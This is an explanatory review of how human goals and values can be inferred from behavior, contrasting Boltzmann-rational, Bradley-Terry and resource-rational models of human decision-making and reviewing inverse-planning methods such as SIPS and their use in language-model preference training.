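# Inferring human goals and values with boundedly rational and resource-rational models of behavior

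## The proposal and the problem it addresses

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Cognitive scientists study how people do this with one another. AI researchers want software that can do it too, because a system that helps people has to know what they are trying to achieve, and people seldom explain that fully. People also make mistakes, which makes their goals harder to infer. Most methods assume that people choose well apart from some random noise. A smaller group of methods models people as reasoners with limited time, attention and memory. In 2024, four researchers argued that AI systems that learn human values should model people this way, using a theory from cognitive science called resource rationality.

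*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze game with locked doors, some keys, a red gem and a blue gem. A player ignores the door to the red gem and uses the first key on a door that leads toward the blue one. The player failed to notice that getting the blue gem required collecting two other keys, and now the gem is out of reach. Most people who watch this will say that the player wanted the blue gem and made a mistake. Even 18-month-old infants seem to reason this way, since they offer help to adults whose plans have just failed. But the moves alone are also consistent with a player who wanted to open that door and stand behind it, and succeeded.

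To choose between the two readings an observer needs a view about how wants turn into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the two parts of such a view precise names. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each state or action, and it represents what the person wants. A *planner* is whatever turns that reward function into behavior, and it contains "all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the inference of a reward function from observed behavior. *Bayesian inverse planning*, which Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Research Statement*, makes the frame for a whole research program, asks of each possible goal how probable the observed actions would be if the person were planning for it:

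P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The first factor on the right is how plausible the goal was before anyone moved. The second is the model of the person, which mostly determines the result. Suppose, using invented figures for the maze, that the observer starts out 49% confident that the player wants the blue gem, 49% that it is the red gem, and 2% that the player just wants to stand behind that door, in which case these moves are certain. If the model assumes that players never plan badly, nobody who wanted either gem would have moved like this, so both gems get a probability of zero and standing behind the door gets 100%. Now suppose the model assumes that players are short-sighted, so that someone after the blue gem wastes the key in this way 30% of the time and someone after the red gem does so 1% of the time. From the same moves, the observer now gives the blue gem a probability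 of about 86% and standing behind the door about 12%.

An observer cannot avoid making assumptions about how a person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of a behavior given a reward function is a sum over all the planners the person might have, each weighted by its probability, and that the sum can't be calculated without those weights. Every method of inferring goals therefore relies on assumptions about human error, whether or not its designers stated them.

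### What the 2024 paper proposes

The usual assumption is that people act optimally, or close to it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives a reason why this assumption has lasted even though it is false in basic ways. Optimality is the basis of expected utility theory, in which a rational person takes the action with the highest average utility. That theory supports algorithms that run at scale and predictions that carry over to new situations. Any replacement has to offer comparable advantages.

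Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that resource rationality can. The authors are Tan Zhi-Xuan, then at MIT and now at NUS, the National University of Singapore; Micah Carroll of UC Berkeley; Matija Franklin of University College London; and Hal Ashton of Cambridge. Their paper, which appeared in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, is a critique of what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They break that approach into four theses:

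- Human behavior is roughly the maximization of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility.
- An AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

They reject all four theses and argue that AI systems should instead follow norms that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. The resource-rational proposal addresses only part of the first thesis. It takes up three paragraphs of section 2.1, in a paper that its authors call intentionally broad, with relatively brief arguments. It is best read as a research direction that builds on earlier technical work.

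The argument for the proposal is that two alternatives fall short. A designer could give the AI system a list of known human biases to correct for, but the list would be limited by present-day psychology, and the system would mistake any uncatalogued bias for a preference. If the system instead learned people's biases from data along with their goals, nothing would constrain the kinds of error it might infer, and it could just as easily conclude that people systematically work against their own wishes. The designer therefore needs a general expectation about which errors people make that rules out absurd hypotheses but still covers errors not yet on any list.

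They propose two priors, which are probabilities fixed before the observer has seen any behavior. The first is over computation time. The observer does not know how far ahead the maze player searched before moving, but treats very long searches as unlikely because they take a lot of computation. A player who looked only a few steps ahead would naturally waste the key. The second prior is over the complexity of mental representations. The player may have been planning with a simplified picture of the maze that leaves out some of the doors, and simpler pictures are easier to hold in mind. Recent work has begun to develop this second part. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* models people who attend to only some of what is in front of them, and tests the inference on synthetic behavior in real-world driving scenes. *More Than Irrational* (2025) takes a similar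 approach to limited memory.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a system with these priors to be able to infer goals from failed plans and mistaken reasoning. They say it may also avoid the problem of telling goals and errors apart. They also argue on ethical grounds that resource rationality is a way to make sense of people as rational while leaving room for mistakes, and that it gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought. For example, a player who studies the maze for two minutes before using the key reveals more about their goals than one who runs straight at the door. The preferences such a system learns are closer to what people would choose if they were more thoughtful and better informed.

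### What resource rationality means

*Bounded rationality* is the older and wider term. It covers any decision-making under limits of time, knowledge and computing power, including decision-making that copes with those limits badly. *Resource rationality* is the narrower hypothesis that people cope with them well. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the resource-rational procedure for a given brain in a given situation as

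the procedure h, among those the brain can run, that maximizes E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

Here u(result) is the utility of the judgment or decision that the procedure produces. The cost depends on how long the procedure runs (t), how much mental capacity it uses (ρ), and what a unit of that capacity would be worth if used elsewhere (λ). Expected utility theory includes only the first term and ranks actions, whereas this formula ranks ways of deciding. People don't solve the formula in their heads, since doing so would use up the time and capacity that a good procedure saves. According to Lieder and Griffiths, evolution, development and learning have already done most of the work of selecting procedures, and people apply the simple rules that resulted.

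The theory is useful because it explains particular biases. For example, people overestimate how often extreme events such as terrorism and plane crashes happen, and give them too much weight in decisions. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, suppose that people judge an action by imagining only a few of its possible outcomes, because imagining each one takes time. The obvious method, imagining outcomes as often as they really occur, works very badly. A person would have to imagine 51 rounds of Russian roulette to turn it down 99.99% of the time. For a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, such as from riding a motorcycle without a helmet, a person would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have even a 50% chance of thinking of the disaster.

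With few samples, a better estimate comes from imagining each outcome o in proportion to

p(o) × |Δu(o) − E[Δu]|

which is its probability times the distance between its utility and the average, and then correcting for the distortion when adding up. In a gamble with just two outcomes this rule gives each of them half of the samples, however rare one of them is. The estimate that results leans toward extremes, but it varies so much less from one occasion to the next that it leads to better decisions. The authors suggest that memory does the job, since extreme experiences leave stronger traces, and they confirmed a new prediction of the model: the more extreme people find an event, the more they overestimate its frequency.

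Observers will infer different preferences from the same choice depending on how they think people make decisions. If someone refuses to fly, an observer who assumes that people weigh risks accurately must conclude that the person strongly dislikes flying or has an extraordinary fear of death. Ordinary preferences are enough to explain the refusal if the observer knows that people imagine only a few outcomes and that crashes are overrepresented among them.

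Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how closely people in general fit the theory. In one set of planning experiments that they review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but used the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. These results support using resource rationality as a loose prior, but count against any system that assumes people are exactly resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths also present resource rationality as a method for generating testable models of the mind, and decline to make it a new standard for judging people. Icard, in *Resource Rationality*, gives it both roles, and the ethical part of the 2024 argument needs it to be a standard for judging people.

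Resource-rational models also risk explaining too much. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) observe in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* that any pattern of behavior can be made to look optimal given enough freedom in choosing the costs. A resource-rational explanation therefore means little until someone has checked its costs against separate evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann raised a deeper doubt years before the 2024 paper. They granted that the theory might supply priors over human planners, but thought this would be extremely difficult in practice, and objected that the theory treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Their objection is strongest where the theory assumes that evolution selected people's mental shortcuts, since a shortcut that was good for reproduction may serve a person's own aims poorly. A prior that assumes only that long searches are rare does not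 depend on what evolution selected for.

### Neighboring ideas

Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality". He wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with behavior compatible with "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). His best-known example is *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose a satisficer is offered seven gambles and hopes to win at least $5. If the second gamble's payoffs all exceed $5, the satisficer may take it without looking at the remaining five. Resource rationality is a standard for judging procedures such as satisficing, which meets it for certain problems in which gathering information uses up resources.

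Resource-rational models also differ from catalogues of biases, which describe behavior without deriving it from more basic assumptions. Prospect theory, for instance, describes how people misjudge probabilities and feel losses more than gains, but doesn't explain why. Psychologists have also proposed so many separate heuristics that, as Lieder and Griffiths complain, it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. A resource-rational model at least makes a prediction, because it derives the heuristic from the problem and the time and effort that thinking takes.

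It is easy to confuse the 2024 proposal with *resource-rational contractualism*, especially as Franklin and Zhi-Xuan had a hand in both. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, ask how an AI system should act when its decisions affect people who want different things. Their ideal is the agreement that those people would reach if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. Since that is rarely possible, the system picks a cheaper mechanism, such as following an existing rule or simulating the negotiation, so as to maximize

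E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C]

where each Δu is one person's gain over having no agreement and C is the cost of the mechanism. The formula has the same shape as Lieder and Griffiths's, a benefit minus a cost of thinking, but the thinker is now the AI. It tells a machine how to decide among people whose interests it already has some idea of, and leaves open how to read those interests off their behavior.

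### What the proposal leaves open

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a better model of how people decide does not show how to represent what they value. They note that most resource-rational work still measures everything on a single scale of utility and subtracts a penalty for computation. Resource rationality does make a utility function less plausible as a description of what a person wants if the person would need an impossible amount of computation to work out whether an outcome satisfies it. But this only removes candidates, and those that remain still measure value on a single scale.

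Their main objection to a single scale is that preferences can be *incomplete*. They give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal. If the options were equal, adding a small sum of money to one would settle the choice, and it may well not. A single number per option cannot represent this. They therefore propose to model decisions in three stages, "evaluate, commensurate, then decide". First, separate procedures assess the options by different values, here freedom and security. The second stage weighs these assessments against each other as far as the person can, and leaves gaps where the person cannot. The third uses the resulting ordering to choose an action. Limits on computation fit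 most naturally in this last stage, which also corresponds to the planner in inverse reinforcement learning. An AI system could in principle work backward through the stages to infer values from decisions. They warn, however, that decisions alone might carry too little information for that, and suggest that language models could learn much of what words like "helpful" and "honest" mean from human text.

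## The assumption that people choose well apart from random noise

Most methods for inferring goals describe human error with a single formula, called *Boltzmann rationality* after a distribution in statistical mechanics. The probability of a choice c grows exponentially with the utility the person can expect from it:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick any option. As β goes to infinity, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. In between, the person makes mistakes, but makes large ones less often than small ones.

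With only two options, the probability of choosing A is exp(βU(A)) divided by exp(βU(A)) + exp(βU(B)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(βU(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. The natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals β times A's utility minus B's. If A is worth one unit more than B, a person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. Choices alone determine only the product of β and the scale of the utilities, since doubling every utility and halving β predicts the same behavior. Many versions of the model therefore set β to 1.

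### Why this formula

One argument for the formula is that it assumes as little as possible beyond what the observer knows. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (*Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, 2020) suppose that a person accepts an average reward within some distance of the best available. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the most random of them (the one with maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann distribution. Its β is lower when the person accepts a larger shortfall from the best reward.

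Another argument starts from an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959: how much likelier a person is to choose A than B should not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows how this leads to the exponential. Suppose the ratio of the two probabilities is some function ψ of the difference in value. With three options, the ratio of A to C must equal the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C, so

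ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

The only increasing functions that behave this way are exponentials, but the argument needs the third option. With only two options, any curve that rises with the difference in value satisfies Luce's axiom, including one built from the normal distribution. The axiom therefore does not require pairwise comparisons, the kind of data that language-model training mostly uses, to follow the exponential form.

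The axiom also fails when options resemble each other. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A Boltzmann chooser picks one of the paraphrases about 91% of the time, although there are only two different answers.

Economists derive the same formula from *rational inattention*, the theory that gathering information before a choice takes effort, so people gather only as much as is worth the effort. Boltzmann rationality can therefore itself be a model of bounded rationality. Its critics dispute whether a single β, the same for every decision, can represent all the ways people fall short of optimal choice.

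### How much language-model training depends on it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers fit a reward model to these votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A newer family of methods skips the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out how it works. RLHF penalizes the language model for drifting from its starting point, and under that penalty the ideal model satisfies

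reward of an answer = λ log(new probability / original probability) + a constant

where λ is the strength of the penalty and the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, so the constant cancels, and developers can fit the language model's own probabilities to the votes. DPO removes the reward model but keeps the same assumption about the voter.

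Raheja and Pochhi's survey lists standard RLHF, its variant GRPO, and the direct methods DPO and SimPO as resting on Bradley–Terry. Three other direct methods do not rest on it: IPO aims for a fixed margin between the better and the worse answer, KTO learns from good-or-bad labels using ideas from prospect theory, and ORPO compares odds ratios. The formula is still in everyday use. *TLRS-DPO* (November 2026), a refinement of DPO, starts from it, and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes reward models trained on Bradley–Terry-style comparisons as the typical way to align a language model with human intent. But it matters less than it did, because developers now take part of their reward from other sources. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two that need no theory of how a voter chooses between two options: automatic checks of answers in mathematics and coding, and rubrics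 that a language model applies to open-ended answers.

Where developers do use the formula, it restricts what they can learn. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that differences between scores have to add up. If A beats B with log-odds of 1 and B beats C with log-odds of 1, then A must beat C with log-odds of 2. Circular preferences break this rule, but preferences with a consistent ranking can break it too, for instance if A beats C with log-odds of only 1. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network cannot remove the resulting error, because no assignment of scores fits such preferences.

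### When errors are systematic

The main objection to Boltzmann rationality is that it makes the probability of an error depend only on how much worse the chosen option is. Human errors also follow systematic patterns, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring among them. Lowering β does not capture these patterns, because the better option remains more likely at any β above zero.

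*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with Tversky and Kahneman's Linda example. People read that Linda is 31 and outspoken, and that she was deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An observer who assumes that people's errors are only random noise, and sees most of them choose the wrong answer, has to conclude that they value it more.

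Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, provided early evidence of how much damage this does. They simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to grade an inference against it. A perfectly rational simulated person computes the value V of each state s with the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

In this equation, a person chooses the action a with the highest average, over the states s′ it might lead to, of the immediate reward r plus the value of what follows, discounted by γ. Chan and colleagues altered one part of the equation at a time. Distorting the probabilities P produced optimists, pessimists and people who overestimate their control over chance. Distorting the reward r produced loss aversion. Lowering γ or stopping the calculation after a few steps produced short-sighted people. Softening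 the maximum produced ordinary Boltzmann noise.

They simulated these people in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. An observer used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 possible reward functions a person had from up to 30 steps of behavior. An observer who treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one who ignored the behavior and kept its starting beliefs. In a grid world, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a distant one is beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes only noise infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

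The result reversed when the observer knew the bias. Every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the person's behavior revealed more than perfectly rational behavior did, because rational people with different wants often do the same thing. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching that driver gave the observer about as much information as raising the probability of the true reward function from 25% to 50%. Even Boltzmann noise can make behavior more informative than perfect rationality would, because the observer can infer how much people mind a mistake from how often they make it.

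An observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, often still did better than one who assumed noise. However, the people were simulated with one bias each, mostly in tiny artificial worlds. Chan and colleagues say that gaining from a bias, rather than just limiting the harm, requires a precise model of it.

No model of a person will be exact, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort inferences about what the person wants. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a possible human whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation,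 yet the squared error of the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this human adversarially, by changing their behavior at exactly the actions the observer saw.

The encouraging result rules out such constructions:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the person's real behavior, averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. The bound holds under two conditions. First, given the correct human model, exactly one reward must fit the data best. Second, the logarithm of the probability of each action must be strongly concave in the numbers that define the reward, for both the real person and the model, where c measures how strongly it curves. Roughly, the second condition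 means that if increasing the reward for chocolate has led someone to prefer it to vanilla, increasing it further can't make them prefer vanilla again.

Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the concavity condition fails, but their experiments still matched the bound's prediction. In one experiment, ten people played a spacecraft-landing game and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play toward how these people actually played, the inferred landing site became more accurate. This is a good reason to improve human models a little at a time. It doesn't show that the goal can be recovered in the first place, because the bound assumes that a single reward fits best and so excludes cases where several fit equally well.

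### When attention varies from one comparison to the next

Even if people had no biases in the usual sense, a single β could still mislead. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the fact that some comparisons are easier to judge than others. Anyone can see that an answer is gibberish, but finding a subtle error in a fluent one takes work. Xing therefore gives each comparison its own β, which measures how much of the real difference gets through to the vote:

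log-odds of the vote = default + β × true difference in value

The default covers anything that influences the vote regardless of value, such as the order or format of the answers. The equation's form comes from rational inattention, where β is high when information is easy to acquire. Xing uses the equation as a simplified description and does not derive it in full.

Suppose three answers have true values A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, and there are no defaults. Let ε be a small positive number.

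| Comparison | True difference | β | Log-odds of the vote | Difference in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

The majority is right every time. But the log-odds don't add up: A over B and B over C sum to 6ε, while A over C is only ε. Since no scores fit all three, Bradley–Terry settles on a compromise. If raters see each pair equally often and ε is small, the fit is close to least squares. With C's score set to 0, it chooses scores x for A and y for B that minimize

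(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε, so A gets 8ε/3 and B gets 10ε/3. B, the worse answer, ranks higher because it won an easy comparison by a wide margin, and the method treats that margin as a large difference in value. More votes of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Xing found the same reversal at ε = 0.4, where A wins about 60% of its votes against either rival and B wins 88% of its votes against C.

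Xing distinguishes comparisons that are *hard because close*, where two answers are about equally good, from those that are *hard because hidden*, where one answer contains a serious flaw that most raters miss. Raters may split evenly in either case, and Bradley–Terry then gives the two answers nearly equal scores. The hidden cases are the worrying ones for AI safety, since they include answers that sound helpful but mislead.

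No other way of analyzing the same votes can reliably tell the two apart. Xing's proof starts with any values for the answers and any levels of attention, β. For each pair, it sets the default to the observed log-odds minus β times the difference between the chosen values. The equation then reproduces every vote share exactly, so the votes can't rule out any choice of values and attention levels. If there are no defaults, the majorities fix the order of the answers, but varying β can still explain almost any distance between them. The number of votes needed to learn which of two answers is better also grows with 1/β², so halving the attention requires about four times as many votes.

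To look for signs of this in real data, Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons and dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce a share as high as the observed one less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

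A single score per model fits the votes closely but not exactly. The misfit is about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after allowing for noise, and counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the result to p = 0.06. The test also doesn't show that attention is responsible, because pooling the votes of people with different tastes, on different prompts, can also create cycles. The excess misfit was largest on coding prompts, where careful judging is hard, and absent on mathematical ones, but there were too few votes per subject to draw a conclusion. Even a good fit would not show that the scores measure value, because if raters like a familiar format, a single score can capture that preference perfectly and Bradley–Terry counts it as value.

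Since the votes lack the missing information, Xing suggests also recording how long raters take. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others', so β varies between people. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), whereas the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore look promising for comparisons that are hard because the options are close. But the bars had no hidden flaws, so the experiment can't show how long people take when they miss a flaw.

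### Discounting votes that look biased

Horter and colleagues also vary β from vote to vote, but they get the extra information from a language model. It reads the prompt and the answers, and estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The vote's β is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k is how sharply it falls. A vote with β near zero hardly affects the reward model. The judge looks at the answer that the person chose, so someone who gets the Linda problem right keeps their full influence.

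The tests used two collections of questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 covering thirty biases, though the researchers left out the ones on stereotyping. They turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the answer that the bias favors. They then simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four, and used those choices to train a small language model, Mistral-7B.

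On CogBias, the model answered 42.4% of questions correctly before any of this training, 67.6% after training with adjusted β, and about 1.7% after training with a fixed or random β. On BRU, the adjusted version scored 49.2%, against 9–10% for the alternatives, but with only 21 test questions its lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant. The objection to Boltzmann rationality predicts the collapse under every fixed β, because no single level of noise can reverse the majority if three votes in four are wrong in the same direction.

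The improvement depends on how well the judge recognizes each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. Every pair contained one correct answer and one biased answer, so recognizing the bias was almost enough to identify the correct answer. Real votes rarely involve such a clear contrast. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

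Their method also learns less from biased votes than Chan and colleagues' results suggest is possible. It gives a biased vote less weight, whereas Chan and colleagues' observer inferred what a person with that bias would have to want to act that way. Discounting a vote loses no information if the bias would produce the same vote whatever the person wants. But the short-sighted driver's swerve was the best evidence of how much that driver cared about speed, and an observer who discounted it as a mistake would have lost that evidence.

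## Modeling people as planners with limited computation

An observer can learn a lot from a short-sighted driver's swerve, but only if the observer knows that the driver is short-sighted. Models of limited planning are meant to include that kind of knowledge. They attribute most of a person's errors to the planning before an action, so they support different conclusions from the same behavior than models that attribute the errors to something else.

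Suppose a person in a maze prefers either the orange exit or the blue exit, and an observer initially assigns each possibility a probability of 50%. The preferred exit is worth 1 more than the other, and β is 2. The exits are equally far away, but the route to the orange one is hard to find. The person goes to the blue exit.

On the Boltzmann assumption, people reach the exit they prefer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881 and the other one with probability 0.119. The priors are equal and cancel, so

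P(prefers orange) = 0.119 / (0.119 + 0.881) ≈ 12%

A second observer allows a 60% chance that the person's search stopped before it found the orange exit, in which case they go to blue whatever they prefer. Someone who prefers orange then ends up at blue with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.648, and someone who prefers blue does so with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.952. This observer gets

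P(prefers orange) = 0.648 / (0.648 + 0.952) ≈ 40%

Next, the same person enters an easy maze with both exits in view, and picks orange. Search limits make no difference here, so both observers use the plain Boltzmann probabilities, each starting from their previous answer:

- Boltzmann observer: 0.119 × 0.881 / (0.119 × 0.881 + 0.881 × 0.119) = 50%
- Observer who allows for limited search: 0.405 × 0.881 / (0.405 × 0.881 + 0.595 × 0.119) ≈ 83%

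For the first observer, the two choices contradict each other and cancel out. The second observer can explain both with one preference, because the mazes differ in difficulty. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, use a similar pair of mazes to object that the Boltzmann formula depends on how good an option is but not on how hard it is to work that out. They add that an assistant who knew the person's limits could offer a hint at the start of the hard maze.

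### Planning a little at a time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a full version of this idea in 2020, for the maze game with keys and gems. Some earlier models of short-sighted people simply ignored any reward beyond a certain number of steps. That fails in a game whose only reward comes at the end, since a player who can't see as far as the gem would have no reason to move in any direction. In the 2020 model, players have a rough sense of which way to go and fill in the details as they proceed:

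1. The player draws a random search budget, which is the number of game states they will consider. A state is a position plus the keys in hand and the doors still locked. After each state the player either continues, with probability q, or is tempted to stop, and the r-th temptation ends the search. The main tests used r = 2 and q = 0.95, for an average of 38 states. Very long searches are rare, and so are very short ones, which would be unhelpful.
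2. The player searches with a noisy form of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* scores each state s by f(s), the cost of getting there plus a guess at the cost of the rest of the way. It always explores the state with the lowest score next. The simulated player usually does so too, but picks each state with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where a larger γ means a more haphazard search.
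3. When the budget runs out, the player adopts the route to the last state they picked. This is usually only part of the way to the gem.
4. The player follows that route exactly. When it ends, or something unexpected happens, they draw a new budget and search again.

This explains the wasted key. The player estimates how much remains to be done by the distance to the gem, ignoring doors, so opening a door near the gem looks like progress. A short search ends before the player discovers a second locked door behind it. Step 2 uses the same exponential as Boltzmann rationality, but applies it to what the player considers while planning. The player then carries out the resulting plan without error.

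To infer goals, the observer has to reason backward from the player's moves. Adding up the probability of every plan the player might have made is not feasible, so the researchers wrote an approximate method called *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS). It starts with a set of hypotheses, ten per gem in the main tests, each consisting of a gem and a partial plan for reaching it. Each time the player moves, SIPS extends only the plans that have run out, then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. The total weight of the hypotheses for a gem is the probability that the player wants that gem.

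Over time most hypotheses turn out wrong, and a few carry nearly all the weight. SIPS can then copy the high-weight hypotheses and drop the low-weight ones. It can also revise a hypothesis, either by changing its goal to a gem near the player's current position or by replanning from the point where the player departed from the plan. Because the modeled player plans a little at a time, the observer can too, and never has to work out the best route to every gem in advance.

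### Results for the first model

The researchers showed eight people ten maze trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, and asked every six steps which gem the player wanted. SIPS's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average human answer, compared with 0.51 for a model that assumed Boltzmann rationality. In one trajectory, the player sets off in a direction that suggests the yellow gem, then turns back to fetch a second key for the blue one. People switched their answer to blue, but the Boltzmann model continued to favor yellow because its assumption of random noise makes it fairly likely that a player will undo their moves.

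The researchers also measured how often SIPS and two Boltzmann observers ranked the player's intended gem first. The ordinary Boltzmann observer estimated the value of states across the whole game before the player moved. The "oracle" observer was given in advance the states the player would visit and concentrated on those, but this information isn't available in real use.

| Method | Correct after ¼ of the moves | After ½ | After ¾ | Preparation time | Average time per move |
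|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS | 74% | 74% | 74% | 3.3 s | 0.9 s |
| Boltzmann, ordinary | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3,326 s | 154 s |
| Boltzmann, oracle | 44% | 60% | 80% | 150 s | 7 s |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than guessing, which would achieve 33% with three gems. Its value estimates had not converged after 250,000 updates, which explains the failure without showing that its theory of people is wrong. The oracle is a fairer test of that theory. SIPS was much more accurate than the oracle early on, since a few moves can reveal a whole plan, but the oracle was more accurate by the last quarter. In a cybersecurity task with 20 possible goals, the oracle was more accurate from the start, with 94% against 65% for SIPS after a quarter of the moves.

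These accuracy figures also favor SIPS because the inefficient trajectories came from simulated players who planned exactly as SIPS assumes, with the same settings. When the researchers simulated players who gave up searching sooner (q = 0.8), accuracy late in the maze game fell from 73% to 53%. In the more important test, which used 30 trajectories from each of five real people, SIPS identified the right goal 79% of the time in the maze game and 73% of the time in a game where players stack lettered blocks to spell a word. These results are encouraging because nobody had fitted the model to those people, though five is a very small sample.

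The observer also had all the rules of the game and a list of 3 to 20 possible goals to choose from, which made inference much easier. Real people have goals that nobody has listed, and often pursue one goal only as a means to another.

### Slips and confused goals

Some errors don't come from planning. Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the house probably just made a mistake in carrying out their plan, but someone who turns back at the bus stop probably failed to plan ahead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two kinds of error to the 2020 model to cover such cases. The agent occasionally takes a random action instead of the planned one, or temporarily pursues a garbled version of its goal, such as spelling "paer" when it means "pear".

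The extended model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the judgments of 18 people on 16 maze trajectories. The largest disagreement with the Boltzmann model came when a player made an irreversible mistake. In one maze, the player spends a key on the first of two doors to the red gem and is then stuck. People recognized at that moment that the player wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann model lowered its probability for red and raised it for yellow, the only gem still within reach, because it assumes a player who has worked everything out, and such a player would almost never make the gem they wanted unreachable. For simple slips, however, the Boltzmann model matched people slightly better than the extended model did.

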